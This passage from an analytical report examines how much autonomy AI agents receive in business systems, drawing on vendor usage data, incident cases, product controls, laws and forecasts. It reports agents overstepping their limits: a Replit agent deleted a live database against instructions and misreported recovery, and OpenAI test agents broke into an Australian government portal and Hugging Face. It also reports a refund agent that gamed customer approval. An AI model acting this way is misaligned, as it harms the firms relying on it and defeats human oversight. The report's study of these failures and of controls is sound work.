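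Some overhang seems likely for experienced programmers, though nobody knows how large it is. Anthropic's data don't show whether the same is true for payments or claims, which rarely appear in them.

### Records from OpenAI

OpenAI has published similar figures on Codex, its agent for coding and other office work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of individual users made at least one request in May for work that would take a person more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues found that this share had risen nearly tenfold since the start of the year.

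A model estimated these task lengths, and Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) points out that they come from a 0.1% sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their queries. The measure also rises when people use Codex more. If one request in 100 is for an eight-hour task, a user who makes ten requests has about a 10% chance of making at least one such request, and a user who makes 50 has about a 40% chance. Some of the tenfold rise may therefore come from people making more requests of the same kind. A request for a long task also doesn't show that the agent completed it or worked without interruption.

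Use of Codex differs most clearly between groups of users. Over four weeks, fewer than 1% of individual users of OpenAI's products used it, compared with 17.3% of users in organisations and almost all of OpenAI's own staff. Johnston and colleagues argue that these groups would look more alike if only the model's capability mattered. They point to differences in access to files and systems, skills, managers' expectations and arrangements for reviewing work. This is a reasonable argument against a purely technical explanation, although OpenAI's staff also have unlimited use and tasks that suit Codex unusually well. A company could remove most of the obstacles they list.

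Usage by OpenAI's heaviest internal users suggests what happens when these obstacles are gone. In June, users at the 99th percentile regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread over several agents. Someone working an eight-hour day would have less than eight minutes to supervise each hour of that work. Users can't approve every action at that volume, so they must rely on tests, spot checks or a review of the finished work.

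The Next Web notes that every figure in the study comes from OpenAI, which profits when people use Codex more. The same caution applies to Anthropic's figures, though its estimates of human involvement are unlikely to help it sell autonomous agents.

### Evidence from outside the vendors

Anthropic has since let outside researchers query its data. Its *Enabling independent research* describes how three groups studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 and were free to publish findings inconvenient for the company. A Stanford University group found that people delegated consequential tasks, which affect others or are hard to undo, in over half of the conversations, but set the direction in nearly three-quarters of them. Consequential requests were most common when people wanted professional guidance, particularly on law or money. Someone who asks Claude about a contract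 still decides whether to sign it, so an agent can have little autonomy even when the stakes are high.

The project also showed that ratings by a model can be unreliable. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only totals. Some questions that had worked on a public set of conversations produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, and nobody could read the conversations to correct them. METR had more success when it compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with developers' known times, and found that the two were correlated. No similar record exists for checking ratings of risk and human involvement.

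Tool downloads provide evidence that doesn't depend on one vendor. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 public tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of the others only read or analyse data. The number of tool packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

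This is good evidence that developers are giving agents the means to act, but it doesn't show how often agents use them or whether a person has to approve first. Stein warns that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers try out, and also counts one installation as a use of every tool in the package. Finance and business tools were 18% of those on offer, but packages in that field had only 5% of downloads. In medicine, Stein found tools that process images but not ones that authorise prescriptions. An insurer's own connection to its payment system would be private, so it wouldn't appear in the data.

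Usage records also miss agents that start by themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the documentation of 30 agents and identified six business products, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and IBM watsonx, whose agents can start when an email arrives or a database changes and then work without a person. The documentation doesn't show how firms set these products up. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) explains that its own measure of AI use in companies counts only work that a person starts, and proposes also recording what became of the work. For an agent that handles claims, this would mean logging whether its decision took effect directly, went to a colleague or was later reversed. If the share of decisions that took effect directly rose for the same type of claim, that would be direct evidence of growing autonomy.

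The vendors' records also end too early to show how firms reacted when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's data end in May and OpenAI's in June.

### Whether other fields will follow coding

Agents may have gained autonomy first in coding because mistakes there are easy to find and undo. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5% of its tasks. A programmer lets it work without approval, automatic tests catch the mistakes, and restoring the earlier version takes ten minutes. Undoing mistakes then takes an average of 30 seconds per task, which is less time than it takes to read most changes. Now suppose an insurer uses an equally accurate agent on claims of 2,000 dollars, and each mistake wastes the whole sum. Without review, mistakes cost an average of 100 dollars per claim, far more than the insurer would pay a claims handler for ten minutes of work.

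In this example the programmer should give the agent more autonomy and the insurer shouldn't, although the agents are equally capable. A fair estimate of the deployment overhang has to account for the consequences of errors, because test scores alone would make the insurer's overhang look large. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published such an estimate for a critical business system.

There are signs that other fields will follow. OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers using Codex through organisations grew 189-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, though from a low base. Within OpenAI, the legal, finance and recruiting departments began using it more than ChatGPT around April 2026. But some of this growth comes from coding done outside engineering departments. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or programming, which they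 can test as a developer would. For example, a finance team that has an agent write a program to reconcile its accounts gets the advantages of software without letting the agent move any money.

Anthropic doubts that the pattern will simply repeat in law, medicine or finance, because checking an agent's output there may take considerable effort, and sometimes the same expertise as producing it. Users can then learn to trust the agent only slowly, since each check takes nearly as much effort as doing the work. Experienced programmers let the agent run and interrupt when something looks wrong, but this also depends on being able to see that something is wrong. A misread insurance policy may go unnoticed until the customer complains.

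Autonomy is therefore likely to spread by type of task more than by industry. Agents should be matching payments to invoices on their own well before they decide insurance coverage on their own. The same difference exists within software, where a programmer can easily restore an earlier version of the code but may not be able to recover customer data that a faulty version deleted from a live system.

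## Failures in live systems and the restrictions that followed

After an agent damages a live system, the company often explains what the agent had access to, what went wrong and which limits have been added. These accounts show how particular restrictions come about, which surveys and usage records rarely do. The best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026 come from software and an AI company's own tests. The cases closest to payments and claims are reported second-hand.

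### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent writes and runs software from a user's description. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying it out when the agent deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent deleted it during a code freeze, when nobody should change the live system, and Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without his approval.

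The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he later recovered it by hand. When he asked what had happened, the agent said it had panicked. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible but false account of its behaviour, and this one had just been wrong about the recovery.

The model ran commands that its instructions prohibited, but Replit's platform made the damage possible. The agent could change the live database while it was still developing the software, and the freeze was only a written instruction to the model, with nothing to enforce it. Blocking the agent's access to the live data would have prevented the damage however the model interpreted its instructions.

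Replit's changes mostly concerned permissions. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation between the development database and the live one, better tools for restoring earlier versions, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The Stack quotes him saying that backups already allowed a one-click restore. It dismisses the affair as overblown, partly because Lemkin believed what the agent told him about recovery. That is a fair assessment of the damage, but the same agent could have deleted data that another customer had added since the last backup.

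Separating the databases removes one of the agent's permissions, but it also makes longer unsupervised runs safer. An agent that works on a copy can make hundreds of changes without approval, since the worst it can do is ruin the copy. A person has to approve only the finished work, before it goes live.

### The outage at Amazon's cloud business

In December 2025 a cost-tracking tool for customers of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, stopped working in one region. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to Reuters' summary of the newspaper's report, engineers let Kiro make certain changes, the agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. PC Gamer quotes one of them as saying that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention".

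Amazon blames user error. It says someone had misconfigured a role, which is a set of access rights, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The company also says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer enquired about it. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

Both explanations of the December outage can be true. The agent's access rights allowed it to delete the environment, and it chose to do so. A person with the same rights could also have deleted it, as Amazon says, but an experienced engineer might have looked for a smaller fix first. Amazon sells Kiro and would rather blame a setting than the product, while the newspaper's sources may have had their own reasons to blame the agent. The public evidence doesn't show whether the access rights or the agent's decision contributed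 more.

An AWS spokesperson said that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default and that users configure what it may do, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. So if the Financial Times' source is right, the engineers had relaxed a limit before the outage. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. It describes this as a general safeguard against misconfigured access, so the rule probably also covers engineers who work without AI. The rule doesn't depend on agents being less reliable than people, so it could stay in force even after agents become more reliable.

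### Test agents that reached other people's systems

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

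The damage was small. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent viewed aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no individual or financial data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or kept its access.

Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, had not deployed the agent, so the case provides little evidence of how well organisations control their own agents. The failure was OpenAI's, because it gave the agent a harmless research task and internet access without a control that limited it to public information. This allowed the agent to go beyond its task.

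OpenAI was also slow to notice. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, following a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and the agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. People can't use a stop button to prevent misconduct that they discover only weeks later.

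When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation took part, according to METR's investigation. The agents could exchange messages, so their failures were not independent. A firm that runs hundreds of copies of an agent can't assume that only a few will misbehave at a time. It may want to limit what the copies can send one another as well as what each can do.

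### Refunds and production orders

Two cases are closer to ordinary business processes, but the public details are thin. The Romanian news site Știrile ProTV reported both, citing the American broadcaster CNBC. In one, IBM found that a customer-service agent had begun approving refunds outside the company's policy. Those refunds had earned it positive reviews, and it was pursuing more of them instead of following the policy. In the other, a drinks manufacturer produced several hundred thousand excess cans because an AI system didn't recognise new holiday labels, treated them as a sign of an error and kept ordering more production. This account comes from a security executive at another company, and the system may not have been an agent in the sense of a language model with tools.

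The published account of the refunds omits the sums involved and the limits the company added. If it is accurate, customer approval was a poor measure of the agent's work, since few customers complain about a refund they weren't entitled to. A better language model might not have helped, because an agent better at earning good reviews could approve even more of these refunds. Ordinary software that checks each refund against the policy would have caught the clear violations, and a daily maximum for production orders would have kept the surplus of drinks small.

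### What incident reports cannot show

These cases don't establish a failure rate, because that also requires the number of actions that went well. Judging whether agents do worse than people requires the same figures for people.

Suppose a firm's agents cause four outages in a year and its engineers cause 20. If the agents made 10,000 changes and the engineers made 100,000, the agents caused one outage per 2,500 changes, twice the engineers' rate of one per 5,000. If the agents also made 100,000 changes, they caused one outage per 25,000, a fifth of the engineers' rate. News coverage of the agents' four outages would be the same in both cases. Even the full counts could be misleading if the engineers keep the riskiest changes for themselves.

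OpenAI's review of billions of runs may not give a reliable rate of break-ins. One known break-in among a billion runs would be a tiny rate, but many of those runs may have had no access to live websites, and a search through old records can miss incidents. The useful denominator would be the number of runs in which an agent could have broken into a system and had some reason to try.

Reporting also favours dramatic failures. Noe Ramos, who runs AI operations at the software company Agiloft, told CNBC that autonomous systems often fail silently and at scale. An agent that overpaid one food-spoilage claim in 50 by 20 dollars would cost an insurer with a million such claims a year 400,000 dollars, but the error would be unlikely to make the news. The shortage of documented failures in claims and payments may mean that firms have kept agents away from these decisions, that the agents work well,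 or that insurers and banks keep their losses private.

Incident databases can introduce errors. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, includes an AI-generated explanation that refers to permanent data loss, but Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data. Counting severe incidents from such entries would overstate the harm.

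Case reports are better evidence about safeguards, because a single failure can show that a safeguard isn't enough. The Replit deletion shows that telling an agent not to touch live data doesn't reliably stop it, which is why companies responded with technical restrictions as well as better instructions.

### Fixed rules in vendors' products

Companies that sell agents now offer more of these restrictions as standard features. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, still promotes autonomous agents, but TechTarget reports that the company has added human checkpoints, testing tools, dashboards, and authentication for higher-risk workflows to its agent product, Agentforce. Salesforce takes early use as a sign that customers want finer control over their agents.

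Such controls divide a process between the model and ordinary code. In a refund, for example, the model could read the customer's message and identify the order. Code would then check the purchase date against the policy, calculate the sum, and require an employee to log in and confirm any refund above a set amount. The model can word its replies differently for each customer, but it can't change the order of the steps or skip the check.

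These features are evidence of what Salesforce thinks it can sell, but not of how many customers use them or why. Customers may use them because agents failed, because an auditor asked for a fixed process, or because the controls came with the product. SAP makes a similar case for rules and trusted records, but it sells the systems that hold those records and so has an interest in the conclusion.

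Calvin Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University whom Das and Aryan quote, would restrict agents more than most vendors would. He calls it a "really bad idea" to let systems execute plans that a language model has generated, because the output is unpredictable. His argument is strongest where code executes the plan without checking it. If only a few actions are permitted and code verifies each one, an unpredictable plan can waste time without doing much harm. In the same article, Vineet Moroney of the technology firm Xoriant claims only that agents' errors are contained when the agents work within processes where one input leads to one output.

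Other suppliers have also moved from requiring approval for every action to sorting actions by risk. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes several such products. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to approve an action or hand back control so that the person can change its details. Microsoft, in a response to a US government consultation, argued that a person should review only uncertain or higher-impact actions.

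Some of the newer controls make approval less necessary. Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which would let a firm reverse a group of an agent's actions at once. An IBM framework restricts an agent in stages. It first slows the agent's use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and shuts it down only in critical cases. With such tools, a firm could let an agent start more work unsupervised because stopping it halfway would be less disruptive. The effect should be greatest in software, where changes are easiest to undo.

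### Laws that require human control

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that score people's creditworthiness and systems that set prices for life and health insurance, but would not normally include a system that handles claims for spoiled food. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of Article 14, an overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button, decide not to use it, and disregard, override or reverse its output.

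The duty applies whatever the system's error rate. Article 14 rules out a system that nobody can stop, but it generally leaves room for one that decides most cases by itself, because being able to override a decision is different from having to approve it. A lender could let software decide thousands of loan applications a day while a small team watches the results and overturns some of them. The lender might hold each payment for a day so that decisions can be reversed.

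These duties don't yet apply. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, The National Law Review reported. If European lenders add human checks in late 2027 without changing their models, and lenders elsewhere don't add them, the law is the likely reason.

California has a stricter rule for one kind of insurance decision. Under a law passed in 2024, an AI system may not by itself deny or delay treatment as medically unnecessary. A licensed health professional has to make that decision, even if an agent would make fewer errors. Because the restriction is aimed at refusals, health insurers may have more freedom to automate approvals. Allianz made roughly the same distinction when it later described the Australian claims system.

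Financial supervisors often regulate how a firm controls its systems without prescribing who makes each decision. In 2023, the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin stating that insurers should govern their use of AI through a written programme and that decisions made with AI must meet the same legal standards as any others. The 12-state pilot for assessing insurers' use of AI continues this approach. An insurer under such supervision needs records, tests and someone who is responsible for the system. It may keep a person involved in each decision because that is the easiest way to satisfy an examiner, but good evidence about the agent could eventually be enough.

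Guidance on agents from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority covers individual actions in more detail. It calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, or boundaries that the user has set. Unusual behaviour should become rarer as agents improve, but a large payment is high-stakes and irreversible however good the agent is. Most of the approvals under this guidance would therefore remain even if agents became more reliable.

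### Liability for what an agent does

A firm is generally responsible to its customers for an agent's mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot only gave information, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as well to an agent that can issue refunds.

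Firms are liable for mistakes made by employees as well as by AI agents, so the liability that people often cite as a reason to keep a person in charge can also favor an agent. Suppose an insurer's staff wrongly reject 2% of claims worth 250 dollars each, an agent wrongly rejects 1%, and the insurer eventually has to pay every wrongly rejected claim. The errors cost an average of five dollars per claim with staff and 2.50 dollars with the agent, so liability gives the insurer a reason to prefer the agent. Unlike a rule that requires a human decision, liability restrains the use of agents less as they become more reliable.

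Rare but very large losses complicate the calculation. If a faulty update leads an agent to reject 10,000 valid claims in an afternoon, the insurer faces 2.5 million dollars in claims at once, plus the cost of finding and correcting the errors. Bengio and colleagues note that methods for pricing agents' failures and deciding who is responsible for them are still at an early stage. As long as a firm can't buy insurance against such a loss at a reasonable price, it may limit its agents even when their average record is better than its employees'. More data on losses would help, but probably more slowly than models improve.

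How suppliers and customers divide responsibility also affects how much autonomy agents are given. In its reply about Kiro, AWS said that the user chooses which actions to permit. A customer who expects to be blamed for a bad setting has good reason to choose a cautious one. If suppliers accepted more liability, customers might grant more permissions, but suppliers would then have a reason to restrict their products.

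Australia is considering stronger duties for developers. After the Medicare incident, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review by its agencies, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans mandatory safety and security standards and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The review also suggested a criminal "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

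These are plans, and OpenAI will probably not face charges over the June incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of an Australian news story, says that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Under the proposed offence, a company's guilt would depend on its precautions as well as the harm. A developer with a very reliable agent could still be guilty if it had neglected an obvious safeguard, so access limits and monitoring would remain worthwhile even after failures became rare.

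The offence is aimed at companies that develop models, not at the insurers and banks that use them. It could still affect those businesses if developers restricted what their agents do for all customers. A firm that had tested its agent thoroughly might then find that its supplier allows less autonomy than the firm would.

### Autonomy that agents earn

The Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents points out that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long and complex tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which firms should choose according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Unlike laws that require a person whatever an agent's record, the report would let firms relax these approvals if agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Developers should use performance data to decide when to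 do this.

An insurer could apply the idea to small claims. If an agent made 3,000 trial decisions without an error, that would suggest an error rate below 0.1%. Errors would then cost an average of at most 25 cents per 250-dollar claim, so the insurer could reasonably stop approving each one. The average could reach 100 dollars for claims of 100,000 dollars. Larger claims also tend to be more complicated, so the agent's record on small claims might not predict its performance on large ones. An agent would therefore need a separate record of reliable decisions for each kind of action before it could act without approval.

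This method works less well for rare disasters. An agent could complete thousands of routine database changes before an unusual situation led it to delete everything. Until then, its excellent record would support giving it the access that made the deletion possible. For such actions, it is safer to remove the permission or ensure that the firm can undo the damage than to rely on past performance.

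Poor performance must also be able to reduce an agent's autonomy. If an insurer stops requiring human approval after 3,000 good decisions but has no rule for restoring it, the agent's limits can only loosen, even if a new model performs worse or customers start to submit a different kind of claim. The insurer could keep checking a random sample of decisions and require approval again when errors exceed a set rate. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that regulation has not yet caught up with autonomy that depends on performance, and a firm that adopted such a system today would still have to follow any law that requires a human decision.

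Firms may also loosen their limits on agents without looking at performance. Chatterjee's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026) calls this "autonomy creep". A team gives an agent access to a tool for one workflow, the agent can then use the tool for every other task, and nobody reviews what its permissions allow in combination. The essay's examples of failures name no companies, so nobody can check them, but the same thing happens when employees change jobs and keep their old access rights. This pattern suggests that some agents will become more autonomous because their owners aren't paying attention, without the agents becoming more reliable or anyone deciding to trust them more.

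### Restrictions that would outlast better agents

A firm's choice to keep a restriction voluntarily depends mostly on how much the restriction costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose a claims handler who costs 40 dollars an hour must approve each payout of 250 dollars, which takes three minutes and therefore costs two dollars. If the agent wrongly pays 1% of claims and the handler catches every error, approval saves 2.50 dollars per claim, slightly more than it costs. If the agent's error rate falls to 0.1%, approval saves only 25 cents per claim, and an insurer that is free to choose would drop it.

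Approval remains worthwhile for longer when a failure does more harm. If a bad change to a cloud service causes an outage that costs a million dollars, and one change in 100,000 is bad, the expected loss is ten dollars per change. A five-minute review by an engineer who costs 60 dollars an hour costs five dollars, so it would pay for itself if it prevented half of these outages. A review that caught every bad change would be worth its cost until the agent failed less than once in 200,000 changes. Amazon's peer review could therefore remain in place through several generations of better models, though the reviewer might be another agent.

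Permissions and caps are likely to last, although firms will probably raise the caps as agents improve. Once a firm has blocked an agent from a live database during development, or from adding a new bank account, the restriction takes no one's time as long as the agent behaves well. Firms place similar restrictions on trusted employees. The restrictions also protect against fraud and stolen passwords, which would remain risks even if agents became more reliable.

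Fixed sequences of steps may last in some processes and disappear in others, depending on why a company uses them. An insurer might use a Salesforce feature to fix the sequence because its agent sometimes skips the policy check, and could switch the feature off if a model upgrade solves the problem. Another insurer might use the same feature because an auditor must be able to follow every decision. It would probably keep the feature after the upgrade, until the auditor accepted another kind of record.

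Legal requirements for a human decision are the clearest institutional limit on agents' autonomy because firms can't drop them when they are no longer profitable, though governments can change them. The EU has postponed its oversight duties by more than a year, while Australia drew up new ones after an incident whose direct effects its prime minister described as minor. A health insurer in California must keep a professional in charge of refusals until the legislature changes the law, even if its agent becomes more accurate than the professional. By then, the agent could be collecting the records, applying the medical criteria and drafting the decision without any other human involvement.

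## Forecasts of agent autonomy and precedents from earlier automation

Most published forecasts about AI agents at work come from market research firms, which sell research and advice to companies that buy technology and often to those that make it. The forecasts give exact dates and percentages, but few define what would count as coming true.

### Forecasts about decisions, cancellations and demotions

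On 25 June 2025, Gartner (2025) published two forecasts that people still quote widely. It predicted that agents will make "at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions" on their own by 2028, up from 0% in 2024, and that "over 40% of agentic AI projects will be canceled by the end of 2027" because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner did not explain how it arrived at either figure. It also published a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested in agents, but this is weak evidence about how many projects will fail.

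Whether the 15% forecast comes true depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose an insurer's agents sort 99,000 emails a day and its staff decide 1,000 payouts. If each sorted email counts as a decision, agents make 99% of the decisions, even though people still decide every payout. There is no agreed way to count work decisions, so people will probably still disagree in 2028 about whether the forecast was right.

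The cancellation forecast is easier to check in principle, but it doesn't imply that agents will become less autonomous. A company could start 100 projects, cancel 40 and give the other 60 more permissions every year. Cancellations are also common with new technology. Exame's *Quatro em cada dez projetos de IA autônoma devem ser cancelados* (2026) cites a report from an MIT project that found only 5% of custom-built corporate AI tools reached operation. If that is roughly right, a 40% cancellation rate for agent projects would be low by comparison.

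Neither forecast seems to have been revised. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) describes a talk in Japan in August 2026 in which an analyst still used the cancellation figure, and Exame repeated both figures in October.

In May 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises would "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discovered only after incidents in production. Gartner sorts agents into four levels, depending on whether they observe, advise, act with approval or act alone. Demoting an agent would typically mean a person has to approve its actions again.

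Exame's *40% das empresas podem desativar agentes de IA até 2027* (2026) points out that the forecast counts companies, not agents. If a company has 100 autonomous agents, each with an independent 0.5% chance of demotion, it has a 39% chance of demoting at least one. The forecast could therefore come true even if 99.5% of agents kept their autonomy. At companies with thousands of agents, at least one would very likely lose a permission at some point.

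Other forecasts from the same firm point towards more autonomy. In April 2026, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 more than half of enterprises would stop paying for AI assistants and prefer platforms that commit to results. It expects this to happen first in time-sensitive work with many approvals, where companies would give authority to agents bound by policies. IT-Online's *Top AI trends in infrastructure and operations in 2027* (2026) reports that in October Gartner predicted half of organisations would use agents "with minimal human involvement in IT operations" by 2030, up from nearly 0% in 2026.

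The October forecast is the most relevant of these to critical business systems, because IT operations include repairing and changing live services. Its starting point of nearly 0% is hard to reconcile, though, with the survey Plumb reported, in which 56% of firms allowed or planned some production changes without human review. "Minimal human involvement" is presumably a much stricter standard than letting an agent make some changes. But if the standard is that vague, the share of organisations judged to meet it in 2030 might be half or almost none, depending on who applies it.

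In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, the earliest due date among these forecasts. Two months earlier, it had predicted that 33% of enterprise software would include agentic AI by 2028. The definitions differ slightly, but the August forecast is for a higher share about two years sooner, and it is unclear what changed in between. Neither forecast measures autonomy, since software can include an agent that customers never switch on.

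### IDC's forecasts for 2029 to 2031

IDC's *From risk to reward* (December 2025) predicts that by 2030 "up to 20% of G1000 organizations will face lawsuits, fines ..." because of disruptions caused by poor control of agents. It also predicts that by 2031 "60% of G2000 CEOs will use agentic AI to inform strategic decisions". The G1000 and G2000 are lists of the world's largest companies, so these figures amount to at most 200 companies and about 1,200 chief executives.

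The words "up to" make IDC's forecast of trouble almost impossible to refute, because it would hold even if no company faced a lawsuit. In the forecast about chief executives, an agent that simulates a merger acts as a consultant and has little autonomy, however important the merger is. Both forecasts are about outcomes years away, and IDC gave no method for either.

An older IDC forecast is the clearest prediction that limits on agents' autonomy will last. IDC expected 80% of critical AI decisions to require human oversight by 2027, with dashboards to explain the decisions, and said this oversight might slow processes down. Nobody counts critical AI decisions, so this figure can't be checked either.

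In November 2026 the firm made a much bolder prediction, that 60% of the 2,000 largest companies will run most of their processes "AI-first" by 2029, with agents taking over operations and decisions (Gibson, 2026, *AI-first business processes will dominate by 2029*). IT-Online's *The five layers AI-first is rewriting* (2026) gives the current figure as 13% worldwide and 9% in Asia and the Pacific. To reach 60% by 2029, the worldwide share would have to rise by almost 16 percentage points a year. In McKinsey's surveys, the share of large companies scaling agents at all rose by 13 points in a year, and running most processes through AI is a far more demanding standard.

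The older and newer forecasts can both be right, because agents could carry out most of the steps in a process while people still make the critical decisions. At Allianz, for example, agents prepare a food-spoilage claim for an employee to approve. The forecasts would conflict only if "AI-first" meant that nobody has to approve those decisions.

Forrester predicts that in 2027 an AI-generated bug will cause a global outage across several industries because companies write and patch software faster than they can test it, according to IT-Online's *In 2027, AI could account for 20% of all business tech spend* (2026). Everyone would notice such an outage, but the argument over Kiro at Amazon suggests that people would disagree about whether AI caused it. Forrester also argues that technology leaders should limit autonomy rather than maximise it, so its forecast fits the advice it gives clients.

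Optimistic and pessimistic forecasts both help firms sell software or research. Slack belongs to Salesforce, which sells agents, and Slack's *Gartner® Top Strategic Technology Trends for 2025* offers readers a report containing the 15% forecast. IBM's *Predictions 2027* (2026) does the same with Forrester's predictions. IDC's analyst on agents advises cloud companies and software suppliers, according to her biography. The announcement about cancelled projects also promotes research, directing clients to a report on how to avoid failure. These commercial interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but a firm gets more attention for a dramatic percentage than for a careful range.

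Forecasting platforms usually set a rule in advance for deciding whether a prediction came true. A good question about autonomy would specify an action, a group of firms and a date. For example, will at least three of Europe's ten largest motor insurers let an agent pay claims of up to 1,000 euros without human approval by the end of 2028? An answer to that question would be more useful than most of the percentages above.

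### Extrapolating the time horizons

One can also extrapolate the trend in agents' capabilities. METR's 50% horizon doubled roughly every four months, from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to at least 16 hours in May 2026.

Firms with critical systems need to know an agent's 99% horizon, the length of task it completes 99% of the time. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, this is 14 minutes on the half-life model and 50 seconds on the Weibull model. If the horizon doubles about every four months, it would reach an eight-hour working day after 5.1 doublings (about 20 months) on the half-life model and 9.2 doublings (about 37 months) on the Weibull model. Counted from May 2026, that would be January 2028 and June 2029, respectively.

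An insurer might care less about long tasks than about getting short ones right more often. The last column of the table therefore shows how long it would take agents to reach a 99.9% success rate on claims that take a person ten minutes.

| Curve | 99% horizon in May 2026 | Months to 8 hours at 99%, doubling every 4 months | Months to 8 hours at 99%, doubling every 7 months | Months to 10 minutes at 99.9%, doubling every 4 months |
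|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 14 min | 20 | 36 | 11 |
| Log-logistic | 4 min | 27 | 48 | 21 |
| Weibull (k = 0.6) | 50 s | 37 | 64 | 37 |

The calculation assumes that the trend continues. If the doubling time is seven months, the Weibull curve's date for a full working day moves from 2029 to 2031. Using the wrong curve would shift the date by about as much as using the wrong doubling time, and faster progress doesn't help to choose between the curves.

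It also assumes that the curve keeps its shape as it stretches. The parameter k has been stable so far. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected its k to have fallen towards the human value of about 0.37. The estimate was instead close to that of other agents, which puzzled him, though the reason may be that the data for any single model are so noisy. If k did fall to 0.37 while the 50% horizon stayed at 16 hours, the 99% horizon would shrink from 50 seconds to less than one second.

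The formula is hard to trust at high reliability because it gives an implausible result for people. The people in METR's data had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half. With k at 0.37, their 99% horizon would be less than a tenth of a second, yet clerks do much longer jobs with 99% reliability. The human curve probably falls early because some of METR's short tasks need expertise that the person attempting them lacked, so it doesn't show how people perform on routine work they know well. The same may be true of agents, in which case the Weibull dates would be too pessimistic for routine claims.

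Finally, the calculation assumes that business tasks resemble METR's, which are mostly software tasks that a program can score. The best agent completed only 12% of the tasks in GDPx, so a firm with messy files and unwritten rules should expect later dates. In a narrow process with good checks, the dates may be much earlier. All these dates are for when agents become capable of the work, and firms must still decide whether to allow it. An insurer whose agent reached 99.9% in 2027, for example, would still have to decide whether to let it pay anyone.

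### The case for slow growth

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Princeton tests, argue in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. Factories gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after owners rearranged their buildings around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect firms to need years to turn better models into products, and longer to reorganise work around them, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

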